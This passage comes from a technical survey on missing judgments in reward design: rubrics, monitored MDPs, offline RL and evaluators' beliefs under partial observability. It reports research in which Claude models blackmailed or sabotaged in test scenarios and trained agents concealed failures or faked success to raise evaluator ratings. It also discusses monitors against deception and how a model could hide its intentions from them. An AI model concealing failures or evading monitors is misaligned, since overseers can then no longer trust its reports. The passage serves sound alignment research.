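The damage also depends on the subject. With the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* doesn't explain the improvement in writing. A quality with zero weight doesn't always get worse, since something the rubric rewards may happen to improve it.

### Overall scores and growing rubrics

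*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) compares an overall score with the weighted sum after 200 steps of training a larger medical model. The weighted sum did better on the difficult part of HealthBench, a medical benchmark, by 56.2 to 50.5. But its answers were about twice as long, and after an adjustment for length it scored 3.8, against 31.9 for the overall score. The developers chose the overall score for training. They suggest that a judge stops raising an overall score once meeting further criteria no longer changes its assessment, whereas a weighted sum rises with each one met.

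The judge still seems to need a list of criteria. Rezaei and colleagues trained one model on overall scores from a judge with no rubric and another on a weighted sum of human-written criteria. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, the first model had a win rate of 42.2% and the second 46.4%.

Their own method adds criteria to the rubric during training. Before each update, a model compares eight pairs of responses, each with one from the current policy and one from an earlier version. It turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new criteria, ending up with about eight per prompt. This raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 46.4% to 55.0%. Adding the same general requirements to every rubric instead lowered the win rate to 44.4%, so criteria drawn from actual responses were more useful than a standard list.

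Adjusting for length makes the gains look smaller. The untrained model had an adjusted win rate of 28.2%, compared with 28.0% for the fixed human-written rubrics and 30.4% for the growing rubrics. The fixed rubrics therefore lose their whole advantage over the untrained model, while the growing rubrics keep a small one. The method is also designed to find differences, so it misses errors that both responses share. If both claim that extra users never slow a network down, comparing them won't produce a criterion against that claim.

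Other methods look for omissions directly. *Rubricon* (2026) has a model write a response that satisfies the current rubric, asks a reviewer what is missing, and adds criteria only for gaps that would matter in any good answer. *RubricArmor* (2026) also repairs rubrics before training, while *MetaRubric* (2026) adapts them to the policy's responses during training. Repairs before training can't cover every habit the policy will develop, but waiting until training may let a bad habit earn some reward before the rubric is fixed.

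*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ignores a random part of the rubric at each training step instead of adding criteria, so a trick that satisfies one criterion earns a reward only some of the time. In the medical run without dropout, a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. Dropping about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training by 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. Peak scores hardly changed, so the method mainly slows the decline. Dropping 60% made the medical results slightly worse than dropping none, probably because the remaining criteria covered too little.

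### Explaining the reasons

One way to address omissions is to write a longer list. Anthropic took another approach in January 2026 with a new constitution for its Claude models. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Mor, Abend and colleagues describe an 84-page document that discusses the reasons for its values. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models must apply broad principles "rather than mechanically follow specific rules" to exercise good judgment in new situations. Some firm rules remain, including a ban on helping with biological weapons. According to Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, Anthropic uses the document to produce training data and rank responses.

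A model can infer defaults about values from the reason behind a rule, because the reason is evidence about cases the rule doesn't mention. Suppose a rule forbids giving out a person's home address. The rule alone doesn't settle whether a model may reveal when that person goes to the gym. If the model knows that the rule exists to stop people from being tracked down, it can work out that the gym schedule is sensitive too. But a mistaken inference about values is harder to detect than one in mathematics, where there is often an answer key.

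When safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model's behavior there may come from earlier training. The best evidence for this comes from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They think Claude 4 models misbehaved in these scenarios because safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, so the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, including from science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude.

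Kutasov and colleagues first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar scenarios, which reduced the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new examples with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to think carefully about ethics. They deleted these instructions before training, much as in deliberative alignment. The AI declined in all the new examples too, but it explained its values more often. Training on the best set of these examples reduced the rate to about 3%.

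Those examples closely resembled the test. A much smaller dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice, provides stronger evidence of transfer. Training on it reduced misbehavior to about 1%, even though the AI in the test has to act on its own. Claude wrote each answer and then rewrote it using the relevant section of the constitution. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%. This process is a new form of the 2022 critique-and-revision method, with an explained section in place of a one-line principle.

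In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the constitution doesn't directly mention the blackmail scenarios and the stories weren't about them. This is good evidence of transfer, but the model still sometimes resorted to blackmail, so it hadn't inferred everything its developers wanted.

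It is also uncertain how much of the improvement comes from the explanations. The better examples differed in general quality as well as in the reasons they gave, and Kutasov and colleagues don't know exactly why the stories help. Training one model on the full constitution and another on the same rules without the reasons would be a cleaner test. The scenarios are also dramatic, and a model that has learned not to blackmail anyone may still repeat a small false claim. Rewriting an answer to follow a section on privacy might leave in the mistake about wifi speed, and the next model would then learn it from the rewritten answer.

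## Can one fixed value stand in for a missing judgment?

The zero and worst-case defaults both put a fixed number where a judgment is missing. With language models, the harm this does is hard to measure because nobody knows what the missing judgment would have been. It is easier to measure in small artificial worlds, where researchers can set every reward and then hide some from the learner. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, came closest to a direct comparison by testing several defaults in the same worlds.

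### The reward that exists and the reward the learner sees

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. At each step, an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The usual model assumes the agent sees every reward.

Parisi and colleagues drop this assumption by splitting the world in two. The environment produces a reward $r^e_t$ at every step $t$, and a monitor determines what the agent sees of it. The agent may see a number or only the symbol $\bot$, which means that the reward is hidden. The monitor also has a reward of its own, $r^m_t$, such as a fee for watching. The agent's goal is to maximize

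$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1}\left(r^e_t + r^m_t\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count a little less. This sum contains the reward that exists, whether or not the agent sees it. If a household robot spills water while its owner is out, it gets no feedback, but the spill is as bad as it would have been with the owner watching.

Counting $\bot$ as 0 can make a losing route look like the best one. Suppose an agent moves between places A, B and C, and can have any move monitored without penalty. Moving between A and B gives a reward of −10 in one direction and +2 in the other, so a round trip totals −8. A round trip between B and C totals 0, which is the best available. But an agent that counts hidden rewards as 0 can leave the −10 move unmonitored and have the +2 move monitored, so that the round trip between A and B appears to total +2.

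### Hidden rewards on a small grid

The main experiments use a 3×3 grid. The agent starts in the top-left cell and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode. In the "Simple" version, all other moves earn 0, and the agent can give up 0.2 in reward to see the reward for a move. "Penalty" adds cells that give a reward of −10 when entered. "Button" also has these cells, but the agent switches monitoring on or off by bumping into a button, and it loses 0.2 for every monitored step. Monitoring starts each episode randomly on or off.

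In all three versions, the best policy reaches the goal without entering penalty cells or paying for unnecessary monitoring. The agents learned by Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the total future reward for each action in each state. Parisi and colleagues trained every agent for 10,000 steps and repeated this with 100 random seeds. Each method always ended with the same behavior:

| Treatment of a hidden reward | Simple | Penalty | Button |
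|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as 0 | Pays for monitoring when it reaches the goal | Also crosses penalty cells unmonitored | Crosses penalty cells to switch monitoring on, then goes to the goal |
| Skip the update | Pays on every move | Pays on every move | Reaches the goal if monitoring is on, moves randomly if it is off |
| Fill it in from a learned table | Best policy | Best policy | Best policy |

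Skipping the update avoids inventing a reward, but the agent then learns nothing about how to act when its rewards are hidden. In Button, its estimates for unmonitored states never changed from their starting values, so it had no basis for choosing one move over another.

Parisi and colleagues also tried keeping separate estimates for environment rewards and monitoring fees. This worked in Simple and Penalty but not in Button, where reducing the fees can require a detour. Choosing actions by the sum of the two estimates left the agent bumping into a wall in one corner. Prioritizing environment rewards made it go straight to the goal without switching monitoring off.

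Other fixed values did no better at finding the best policy. When hidden rewards counted as −10, the agent always sought monitoring. When they counted as +1, it avoided monitoring and never went to the goal, because wandering unmonitored appeared to earn 1 at every step.

A short calculation explains these results for the versions with a fee per move. If a move has a true reward of $r$, monitoring costs $c$ and a hidden reward counts as $d$, the most the agent can appear to earn from the move is $\max(r-c,\ d)$. With $c = 0.2$, this gives:

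| Move | True reward | Hidden counts as −10 | Hidden counts as 0 | Hidden counts as +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Ordinary move | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Entering a penalty cell | −10 | −10 | 0 | 1 |

If every missing reward is set to +1, all moves look equally good. If it is set to 0, the agent can't tell a penalty cell from an ordinary one. Only −10 keeps the moves in the right order, because no real reward is lower, but it also makes the agent keep using monitoring long after it has learned what each move is worth. None of the three values produces the best policy, but losing 0.2 per move to monitoring is a much smaller failure than walking through a cell that takes away 10.

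The learned table avoids both problems. It stores the average reward the agent has seen for each action in each environment state, and the agent uses that average whenever the reward is hidden. The entries don't depend on the monitor, so once the agent has seen that a cell carries a penalty of 10, it counts that penalty whether or not the reward is hidden.

Parisi and colleagues prove that this method converges to the best policy when there are finitely many states and actions and three conditions hold:

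- The agent can get from any combination of environment and monitor states to any other.
- For every action in every environment state, there is some way for the agent to see the reward.
- The monitor is truthful, so it either shows the real reward or hides it.

With enough exploration, the agent then sees every reward infinitely often, and the averages approach the true expected rewards. From there, the usual proof for Q-learning applies. Learning can still be slow. When the rewards in Button were noisy, the agent needed 11,312 steps on average, compared with 5,640 for an agent that saw every reward.

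The second condition is hard to meet with language models. If graders never see the reasoning, or never read the ends of long responses, there are no observations to average. A language model also rarely writes the same passage in the same context twice, so a table of averages wouldn't be enough even if graders occasionally saw every part. Filling in the missing judgments would require an estimator that generalizes, which could overrate unfamiliar text.

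### Zero labels in recorded data

Results from robotics seem to contradict the grid experiments. In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) studied learners that learn only from recorded behavior. A robotics team might have a few recordings with rewards and many without. Yu and colleagues gave every unlabeled step a reward of zero, which often worked better than estimating the rewards with a model trained on the labeled steps.

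| Simulated task | Labeled data only | Zero for unlabeled data | Estimated rewards | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping, with random extra data | 77.1 | 78.6 | 67.6 | 86.1 |
| Hopping, with mediocre extra data | 77.1 | 64.4 | 51.7 | 64.6 |
| Medium maze | 17.2 | 82.7 | 0.0 | 83.1 |
| Large maze | 0.7 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 50.2 |
| Doors and drawers | 33.4 | 56.4 | 41.0 | 59.4 |

They also prove a lower bound on the performance of the learned policy $\pi$. In outline,

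$$J(\pi) \ge J(\pi_\beta) - \text{reward bias} - \text{sampling error} + \text{improvement}$$

Here $J$ is the expected total reward, and $\pi_\beta$ is the average behavior in the combined data. The improvement term is what the learner gains by choosing better actions than the recorded average, judged by the data it has.

The reward bias is the cost of using wrong labels:

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\bigl(d_\beta(s,a)-d_\pi(s,a)\bigr)\bigl(1-f(s,a)\bigr)\,r(s,a)$$

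In this formula, $d_\beta$ and $d_\pi$ are how often action $a$ occurs in state $s$ in the data and under the learned policy, and $f$ is the share of records of that action with a real label. Suppose an action has a true reward of 0.8, but only a quarter of its records are labeled. If the rest are filled with zeros, its average reward in the data is 0.2. The missing 0.6 increases the bias if the action is less common under the learned policy than in the data, and reduces it if the action is more common.

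The sampling error comes from having too few records to know what an action leads to. It is proportional to

$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sqrt{\frac{D(s)}{n(s)}}\right]$$

where $D(s)$ measures how far the learned policy departs from the data in state $s$, and $n(s)$ is the number of records for that state. Four times as many records halve the error if the policy departs from the data by the same amount. Zero-labeled data can therefore help overall by reducing the sampling error more than it increases the bias. This is more likely in long tasks. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the factor in front of the bias 10 times larger, but the one in front of the sampling error about 110 times larger.

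Filling in zeros for missing judgments does little harm if the labeled records are a random sample. If one record in a hundred has a label, true rewards of 0.8 and 0.4 become averages of 0.008 and 0.004, and the better action still has the higher average. The labels aren't a random sample if annotators skip mostly the ends of responses.

Zeros can beat estimates because they never overrate an action, so the policy has no overrated actions to exploit. However, part of their advantage in these experiments came from having few labels. On the hopping task with mediocre extra data, zeros scored 64.4 and estimates 51.7 with 10,000 labeled expert steps, but the gap shrank to 99.2 versus 96.7 with 20,000.

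### Why zero worked for the robots

Yu and colleagues make zero the lowest possible reward, shifting a task's reward scale if necessary, so their default is the worst case. On the grid, the comparable value is −10, which kept the moves in the right order. An ordinary move there earned zero, so counting a penalty as zero made it look harmless.

The robot learners also couldn't exploit missing labels the way the grid agents did, because a learner working from recordings can't change which of them have labels. A grid agent could leave a bad move unjudged by skipping monitoring, or accept the penalty for monitoring to have a good move judged.

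Finally, the training method discouraged the robot learners from departing from the recorded behavior. The per-token reference penalty does something similar for language models, though a language model in reinforcement learning still generates new text. Staying close to the data may have mattered more than the zeros. In the door and drawer tasks, about 60% of the unlabeled data succeeded, so zero was often the wrong label. When Yu and colleagues filtered the data so that 5%, 50% or 90% of it succeeded, the average success rates after training were 21.4%, 54.3% and 57.4%. The learner did worst with the 5% data, where the zeros were most accurate. It apparently benefited from staying close to good behavior, even when that behavior had the wrong rewards.

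*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) provides stronger evidence for this explanation. On many standard datasets, learners of this kind produced good and safe policies even when every reward was zero or had its sign reversed. Their pessimism about unfamiliar situations encourages them to stay within the recorded behavior, which is often sensible because of how people usually collect data. If a learner can succeed with reversed rewards, its success with zeros is weak evidence that zero is a good substitute for the missing judgments.

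Zero labels can also hurt when the extra data is poor. In one hopping test, the labeled data was mediocre and the unlabeled data was random. Adding the random data with zeros lowered the score from 28.7 to 9.9, while adding it with true rewards raised the score to 38.9. Yu and colleagues got 33.2 by keeping the zeros but giving more weight to unlabeled steps that looked promising by the learner's own cautious estimates. A fixed label can therefore still be useful if the method also adjusts how much each unlabeled example counts.

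### Assuming the worst about what stays hidden

The learned table can't help when a reward is never visible. If two possible worlds look identical to the agent but have different best policies, no amount of exploration will reveal which policy is right. Parisi and colleagues suggest choosing the policy that does best in the worst of these worlds:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \min_{m' \in [m]} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\left(r^e_t+r^m_t\right)\,\middle|\,\pi, m'\right]$$

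Here $[m]$ is the set of worlds that the agent can't distinguish from the real one, $m$. This is called the minimax policy.

Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues turn this into a learning method in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025). In their example, an agent can go right, where there is a snake; up, where there is some gold; or left, where there is either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. It can never see the result of going left, so it should take the gold.

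Giving the lowest score to everything unseen from the start would cause a different problem. The agent would avoid actions it hadn't checked yet, including those it could easily have checked. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore alternate between two kinds of training episodes. In "observe" episodes, the agent gets a bonus for trying actions whose rewards it has never seen. The bonus depends on how likely it still is that another attempt will reveal the reward. After $n$ failed attempts, the upper estimate of that probability is

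$$1-e^{-b/n}$$

where $b$ sets the level of confidence. With $b = 5$, for example, it is 39% after 10 attempts and 5% after 100.

In "optimize" episodes, the agent pursues reward and assigns the lowest possible value to any environment reward it has never seen. Once it has seen a reward, it uses the observed average plus a bonus for remaining uncertainty. As training continues, the rewards still assigned the lowest value are increasingly those that repeated attempts have failed to reveal.

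The method has a guarantee even when some rewards are never visible. For any chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, there are settings for which, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax policy's value at all but

$$\tilde{O}\left(\frac{|S||A|H}{\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^5\rho}\right)$$

steps. $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $H$ is the maximum episode length, and $\tilde{O}$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The smallest nonzero probability of seeing a reward is $\rho$. If a reward is visible one time in 20, the bound is 20 times larger than if it is always visible. Kazemipour and colleagues show in a simpler setting that this dependence on $\rho$ is essentially unavoidable.

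The method was tested on a grid with a treasure worth 1, gold worth 0.1 and a snake that carried a penalty of 10. Some other cells carried the same penalty, but the agent could never see it there. The agent still learned to avoid those cells and reach the treasure, even when monitoring showed rewards only 5% of the time. An earlier algorithm kept entering the cells with hidden penalties because nothing corrected its random starting estimates for them.

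This was a favorable test for pessimism, since the hidden cells really were harmful. If they had contained treasure, the agent would have avoided them just the same. How much this costs depends on the stakes. Suppose a hidden action leads to the treasure with probability $p$ and otherwise to the snake, and the safe alternative is the gold. The hidden action is better on average only if

$$p - 10(1-p) > 0.1$$

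which requires $p$ to be above about 92%. If the snake cost only 0.1, the threshold would be about 18%. The worst-case default is therefore reasonable when a mistake would be much worse than a success would be good. When the stakes are more even, it can make an agent reject actions that would probably have been worthwhile.

### Caution about unfamiliar cases

A case with an unseen reward may closely resemble many cases with seen rewards, but a uniform worst-case score ignores this. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) replaced the learned table with a neural network that can generalize. Their simulated robot waters plants in a 10×10 room. It earns 1 for watering a plant that needs it and loses 1 for overwatering and 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. The room has more than $10^{21}$ possible states, far too many for a table.

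When the robot could accept a penalty in exchange for monitoring, the learned reward produced a nearly optimal policy, while counting hidden rewards as zero and skipping updates both did worse. In another version, the robot could see rewards only in the left half of the room. With the learned reward, it still watered the plants properly in both halves. Assigning the worst-case value to every unseen reward would have given it no reason to water anything in the right half.

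Mohammedalamen and Bowling then added cacti to the right half, where watering one reduced the reward by 1. The robot watered them about as often as the ordinary plants. The cacti looked different from the plants, but the robot had seen no reward that depended on the difference.

To make the robot more cautious, the method trains 500 reward networks from different random starting points. Their estimates tend to be similar on familiar cases and to differ on unfamiliar ones. At each update, the method samples ten networks and trains the policy on the average result from the $k$ networks that give it the lowest estimates. Setting $k$ to 10 ignores the differences between networks, while setting it to 1 uses only the lowest estimate. This combines the inferred default with the worst-case one, because the penalty for uncertainty is large only where the estimates differ.

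The test room had ordinary plants and cacti in the monitored half, and new kinds of plants in the unmonitored half. A policy trained with a single reward network watered one new kind 4.01 times per episode, though this varied widely between runs. Mohammedalamen and Bowling think the network treated it as a kind of "super-plant", because its numerical code was the opposite of a cactus's. With $k$ set to 5 or 1, the robot watered this new kind about 80% less often. It also watered ordinary plants 16% to 30% more often than the single-network policy, so it hadn't become reluctant to water plants in general.

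Part of the improvement on ordinary plants may come from using many networks, since a group of them is often more accurate than one. The results also measure how often the robot watered the new plants, not whether it should have. If those plants had needed water, the same caution would have let them dry out. The method depends on the networks disagreeing. If they all mistake a cactus for an ordinary plant, even the most pessimistic estimate will favor watering it.

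### What a stated reward leaves open

These methods treat a reward as reliable whenever the agent sees it. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) deals with a reward function that always returns a number, but whose author didn't foresee every situation. In its example, Alice writes a reward for a robot, Rob, which should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Her training map has no lava, so she doesn't think about lava. Rob then has to cross a new map that has some.

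If Rob takes the reward literally and it has no term for lava, lava costs nothing. Inverse reward design instead treats the stated reward $\tilde r$ as evidence about the reward $r^*$ that Alice really wants:

$$P(r^* \mid \tilde r) \propto P(\tilde r \mid r^*)\,P(r^*)$$

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) sets out the important assumption that a designer is likely to choose a stated reward if it leads to behavior that is truly good *in the training environment*. Suppose Alice left out a penalty for grass, and Rob walked across the grass on the training map. If she minded, she would probably have noticed and fixed the reward, so the omission is some evidence that she doesn't mind. Leaving out a penalty for lava is no such evidence, because Rob's behavior on the training map would have been the same whatever she thought of lava. After the inference, Rob is still uncertain whether lava is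 harmless or disastrous.

That uncertainty keeps Rob out of the lava only if he also plans cautiously. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to do this, including maximizing the worst-case reward for each state or for each whole route. Filling each gap with its own worst case can make the default more pessimistic than any single plausible reward. Suppose one plausible reward gives lava −5 and ice +5, and another gives the opposite. A route that crosses both totals 0 under either reward, but −10 if Rob takes the worst value for each terrain separately.

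In the experiments, combining the inference with cautious planning led Rob to avoid lava, even when the reward's designer had no explicit feature for lava and Rob had to rely on raw observations of the terrain.

The same reasoning could apply to a rubric. If its author read many padded answers and still added no criterion against padding, the omission is some evidence that padding is acceptable. If the author read only short answers, the omission is almost no evidence either way, and a zero weight would be a guess. But caution has the same drawback here as in the other cases. Rob would also avoid unfamiliar terrain that was safe and faster, and a model trained this way could avoid a new kind of explanation because the rubric's author had never seen one.

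## What evaluators assume about what they cannot see

Someone who rates an account of finished work has to guess what the account leaves out. If it mentions no problems, the rater may assume there were none or suspect that something went wrong.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* analyzes RLHF when evaluators must guess about parts of an output they cannot see. It assumes that evaluators rate each output by the value they expect it to have, given their beliefs about the hidden part. Training on these ratings favors outputs that look good to the evaluator, which may not be good.

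### When a clean result may hide a failure

Suppose a model attempts a task for a user. A success is worth +2, a failure that the model reports openly is worth −1, and a failure that it conceals is worth −2. The evaluator sees either a reported failure or a clean result, which could be a success or a concealed failure. If the evaluator believes that a clean result is a success with probability $p$, its rating is

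$$2p - 2(1-p) = 4p - 2$$

Concealing a failure therefore earns more than reporting it whenever $4p - 2 > -1$, or $p > 1/4$. Even an evaluator who thinks a clean result is twice as likely to be a concealed failure as a success ($p = 1/3$) gives it −0.67, which is higher than the −1 for a reported failure.

The value of $p$ is the evaluator's own default. At $p = 0$ it is the worst-case default, and at $p = 1$ it gives a clean result full marks. A value in between is an inferred default that a person estimates.

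Giving the evaluator more accurate beliefs doesn't remove the model's incentive to conceal failures. Suppose the task succeeds 60% of the time. If the model reports every failure, the evaluator should trust clean results completely, so a concealed failure would earn +2. If the model conceals every failure, an accurate evaluator lowers $p$ to 0.6, but a clean result still earns +0.4.

An evaluator who could rate each policy as a whole, with beliefs fitted to that policy, would rate the honest policy above the concealing one. Their average ratings would be 0.8 and 0.4, which are their true values. *When Your AIs Deceive You* proves that this holds generally for an evaluator who knows the policy and reasons perfectly, but calls these assumptions unrealistic. In ordinary training, the evaluator compares individual outputs, so the trust built by honest outputs also raises the rating of a concealed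 failure.

Distrust has a cost too. Suppose the model can attach proof of a success, but the user doesn't want to read it, so the output is worth only 1.5. The proof improves the rating whenever $1.5 > 4p - 2$, or $p < 0.875$. The evaluator's trust then determines what the model learns to do:

| Trust in a clean result | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | Adds unwanted proof | Reports it |
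| 25% to 87.5% | Adds unwanted proof | Conceals it |
| Above 87.5% | Leaves out the proof | Conceals it |

No level of trust produces the best behavior, which is to leave out the proof and report failures. With these numbers, low trust does less damage than high trust if the task succeeds less than two thirds of the time.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Write $\tau$ for everything that happens in a run, $O(\tau)$ for the part the evaluator sees, and $G(\tau)$ for the run's true value. If $B(\tau' \mid o)$ is the probability the evaluator gives to $\tau'$ after seeing $o$, the run's apparent value is

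$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B(\tau' \mid O(\tau))\, G(\tau')$$

The average of $G$ over a policy's runs is its true performance, $J(\pi)$. The average of $G_{\text{obs}}$ is its apparent performance, $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$. RLHF favors the policy with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$ under four assumptions:

- What the evaluator sees follows deterministically from what happened.
- The evaluator tends to prefer the run with the higher expected value, with a standard formula for how often.
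- The reward model learns from unlimited comparisons.
- The training method treats the evaluator as having seen everything.

The evaluator overestimates some runs and underestimates others. Let $\bar{E}^+$ be a policy's average overestimation, counting zero for runs that the evaluator doesn't overestimate, and let $\bar{E}^-$ be its average underestimation. Compared with another policy, a policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its $\bar{E}^+$ and $J_{\text{obs}}$ are both higher, and *overjustification* if its $\bar{E}^-$ and $J$ are both lower. In overjustification, the policy gives up real performance to reduce the evaluator's underestimation.

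The main theorem is that a policy that is best by $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not by $J$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a policy that is best by $J$ but not by $J_{\text{obs}}$.

The proof is short. For every run, overestimation minus underestimation equals apparent value minus true value, so on average

$$\bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

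The policy that looks best has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$, so the right-hand side is larger for it. The left-hand side must be larger too, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation. The example shows both when $p = 0.5$ and the task succeeds 60% of the time:

| Policy | $J$ | $J_{\text{obs}}$ | $\bar{E}^+$ | $\bar{E}^-$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports failures, omits proof | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0 | 1.2 |
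| Conceals failures, adds proof | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |

The theorem describes the form a failure must take, but not how often failures occur or how large they are. It also doesn't require an intention to deceive. And overestimation alone doesn't make a policy bad, since even the best available policy can look better than it is.

In another of the paper's examples, no way of rating what is visible makes the best option win. The best option and a worse one normally look identical, but the best one occasionally ends in a visibly different result. If the evaluator favors the usual appearance, the worse option earns more because it always produces that appearance. If the evaluator favors the other appearance, a third option that always produces it wins.

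The paper's experiments used simulated evaluators who saw only the log of an agent installing two software packages. In one setting, the agent could hide a failed second installation, so a silent log could mean either that the installation had failed or that the agent had never tried it. A failure subtracted 5 points, and hiding it subtracted $r$ more. The theory predicts that the agent will hide failures until the probability the evaluator assigns to a silent log hiding one exceeds $5/(5+r)$, which is 83% for $r = 1$ and 50% for $r = 5$. The trained agent switched between hiding and not hiding failures where the theory predicted.

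In another setting, the second installation had only a 10% chance of success, so the agent should have stopped after the first. But the evaluator was 90% sure that a silent log meant a hidden failure. The agent learned to attempt the second installation openly, because a visible failure looked better to the evaluator than a silent log.

### Correcting for the evaluator's belief

If a developer knows what evaluators believe about the parts they cannot see, the developer can build that belief into the reward model. A high rating for a clean result would then count as evidence of what the evaluator *thinks* happened. In four test settings, standard training produced the wrong policy every time, while training that used the evaluator's correct belief produced the best policy in three.

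In the remaining setting, the ratings didn't contain enough information. Suppose $p = 0.5$ in the running example and the developer knows it. A clean result gets a rating of 0, so the values of a success and a concealed failure must add up to zero. The true values of +2 and −2 fit, but so do −10 and +10, which would teach the model to fail and hide the failure. If some clean results also come with an independent check that raises the evaluator's trust to 90%, and these get a rating of 1.6, then only +2 and −2 fit both ratings.

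The general condition uses two matrices. $\mathbf{B}$ turns the true values of runs into the values the evaluator expects, and $\mathbf{\Gamma}$ adds up the rewards of a run's separate steps. Unlimited comparisons determine the true values, up to a constant that doesn't affect any choice, exactly when

$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma} = \{0\}$$

The condition is that any change in step rewards that changes the runs' values must also change their average value under at least one belief the evaluator might form. Both successful settings with unwanted proof met this condition. The other successful setting did not, and the paper attributes its success to luck. When the condition holds, a small enough error in the assumed belief causes only a small error in the inferred values. When it fails, some values that fit the ratings lead to worse policies than uncorrected training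 does.

It is unrealistic to specify what an evaluator believes about every possible course of events, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, represent beliefs as the strengths of a set of features. They discuss a simulated robot hand that learned to hover in front of a ball because evaluators watching on video thought it was grasping the ball. A developer who knows this can attribute the approval to the feature "grasps the ball". The ambiguity about what the evaluator values disappears if the evaluator's beliefs across all observations span every feature combination that can occur.

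Nobody has a list of the features a person uses to evaluate an output. Lang and Forré show that a richer set of features can be used instead if a linear map translates it into the person's features in a way that fits the person's beliefs. They suggest building such a set from the internal representations of large AI models, but haven't tested this.

### Guesses about ability and later consequences

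Evaluators also make assumptions about what a model can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A labeler who sees everything in the clips but expects perfect driving may prefer the cliff road. If training then produces an imperfect driver that takes that road, the car may go over the edge.

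Dandekar and colleagues changed human labelers' preferences by priming them with different beliefs about the agent's abilities. Their simulations suggest that labelers should usually assume the agent is as capable as training can make it, which is often less than perfect. This remedy is more practical than modeling a labeler's whole belief, because a developer can tell labelers how capable the model is likely to be.

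Consequences can also arrive after the rating, so a user who sees all of a model's advice may still mispredict how it will turn out. *RLHS* (2025) treats this problem as separate from partial observability and proposes collecting feedback after simulating what happens next.

### Showing the evaluator more

A developer can also reduce the need to guess. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) describes the opposite, which it calls interference, where an assistant's action gives a person less information about the situation than another available action would.

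Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, argue that hand-written models of belief don't transfer to open-ended tasks. They instead train a monitor that reads the full record of a run and writes a critique. A fixed verifier checks the critique, and the agent loses reward if the verifier confirms deception. In the running example with $p = 0.9$, concealing a failure raises the agent's rating from −1 to +1.6, so a reliable penalty above 2.6 would make reporting the failure more rewarding than concealing it.

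Li and colleagues prove that with a perfect verifier and large enough penalties, every equilibrium has an accurate monitor and an honest agent. The result still holds with some verifier error, as long as accurate critiques score higher than false ones and the penalties stay large enough. In role-playing tests, the method beat the strongest alternative by 26.0% at reducing deception. It also beat the alternatives on success without deception, by 15.3% in search questions and 39.8% in simulated shopping.

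Those gains persisted when a weaker model monitored a stronger one, but the models had at most 8 billion parameters. The monitor also needs a complete record. If that record includes the chain of thought, the zero default no longer applies to reasoning, and the model may learn to hide its intentions there.

### When measured work competes with unmeasured work

Unmeasured work can suffer even when nobody has a false belief about it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, analyze how to pay a worker who has several tasks. Their example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so the teacher may neglect those.

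Let $t_1$ be effort on the measured task, $t_2$ effort on the unmeasured one, and $C(t_1, t_2)$ the burden of both on the worker. Since the worker isn't paid for $t_2$, they do it only up to the point where more would add to that burden. One more unit of $t_1$ then changes $t_2$ by $-C_{12}/C_{22}$, where the subscripts on $C$ denote second derivatives. If $C_{12}$ is positive, effort on one task makes the other more tiring, so $t_2$ falls, whereas a negative $C_{12}$ means that effort on one makes the other easier, so $t_2$ rises.

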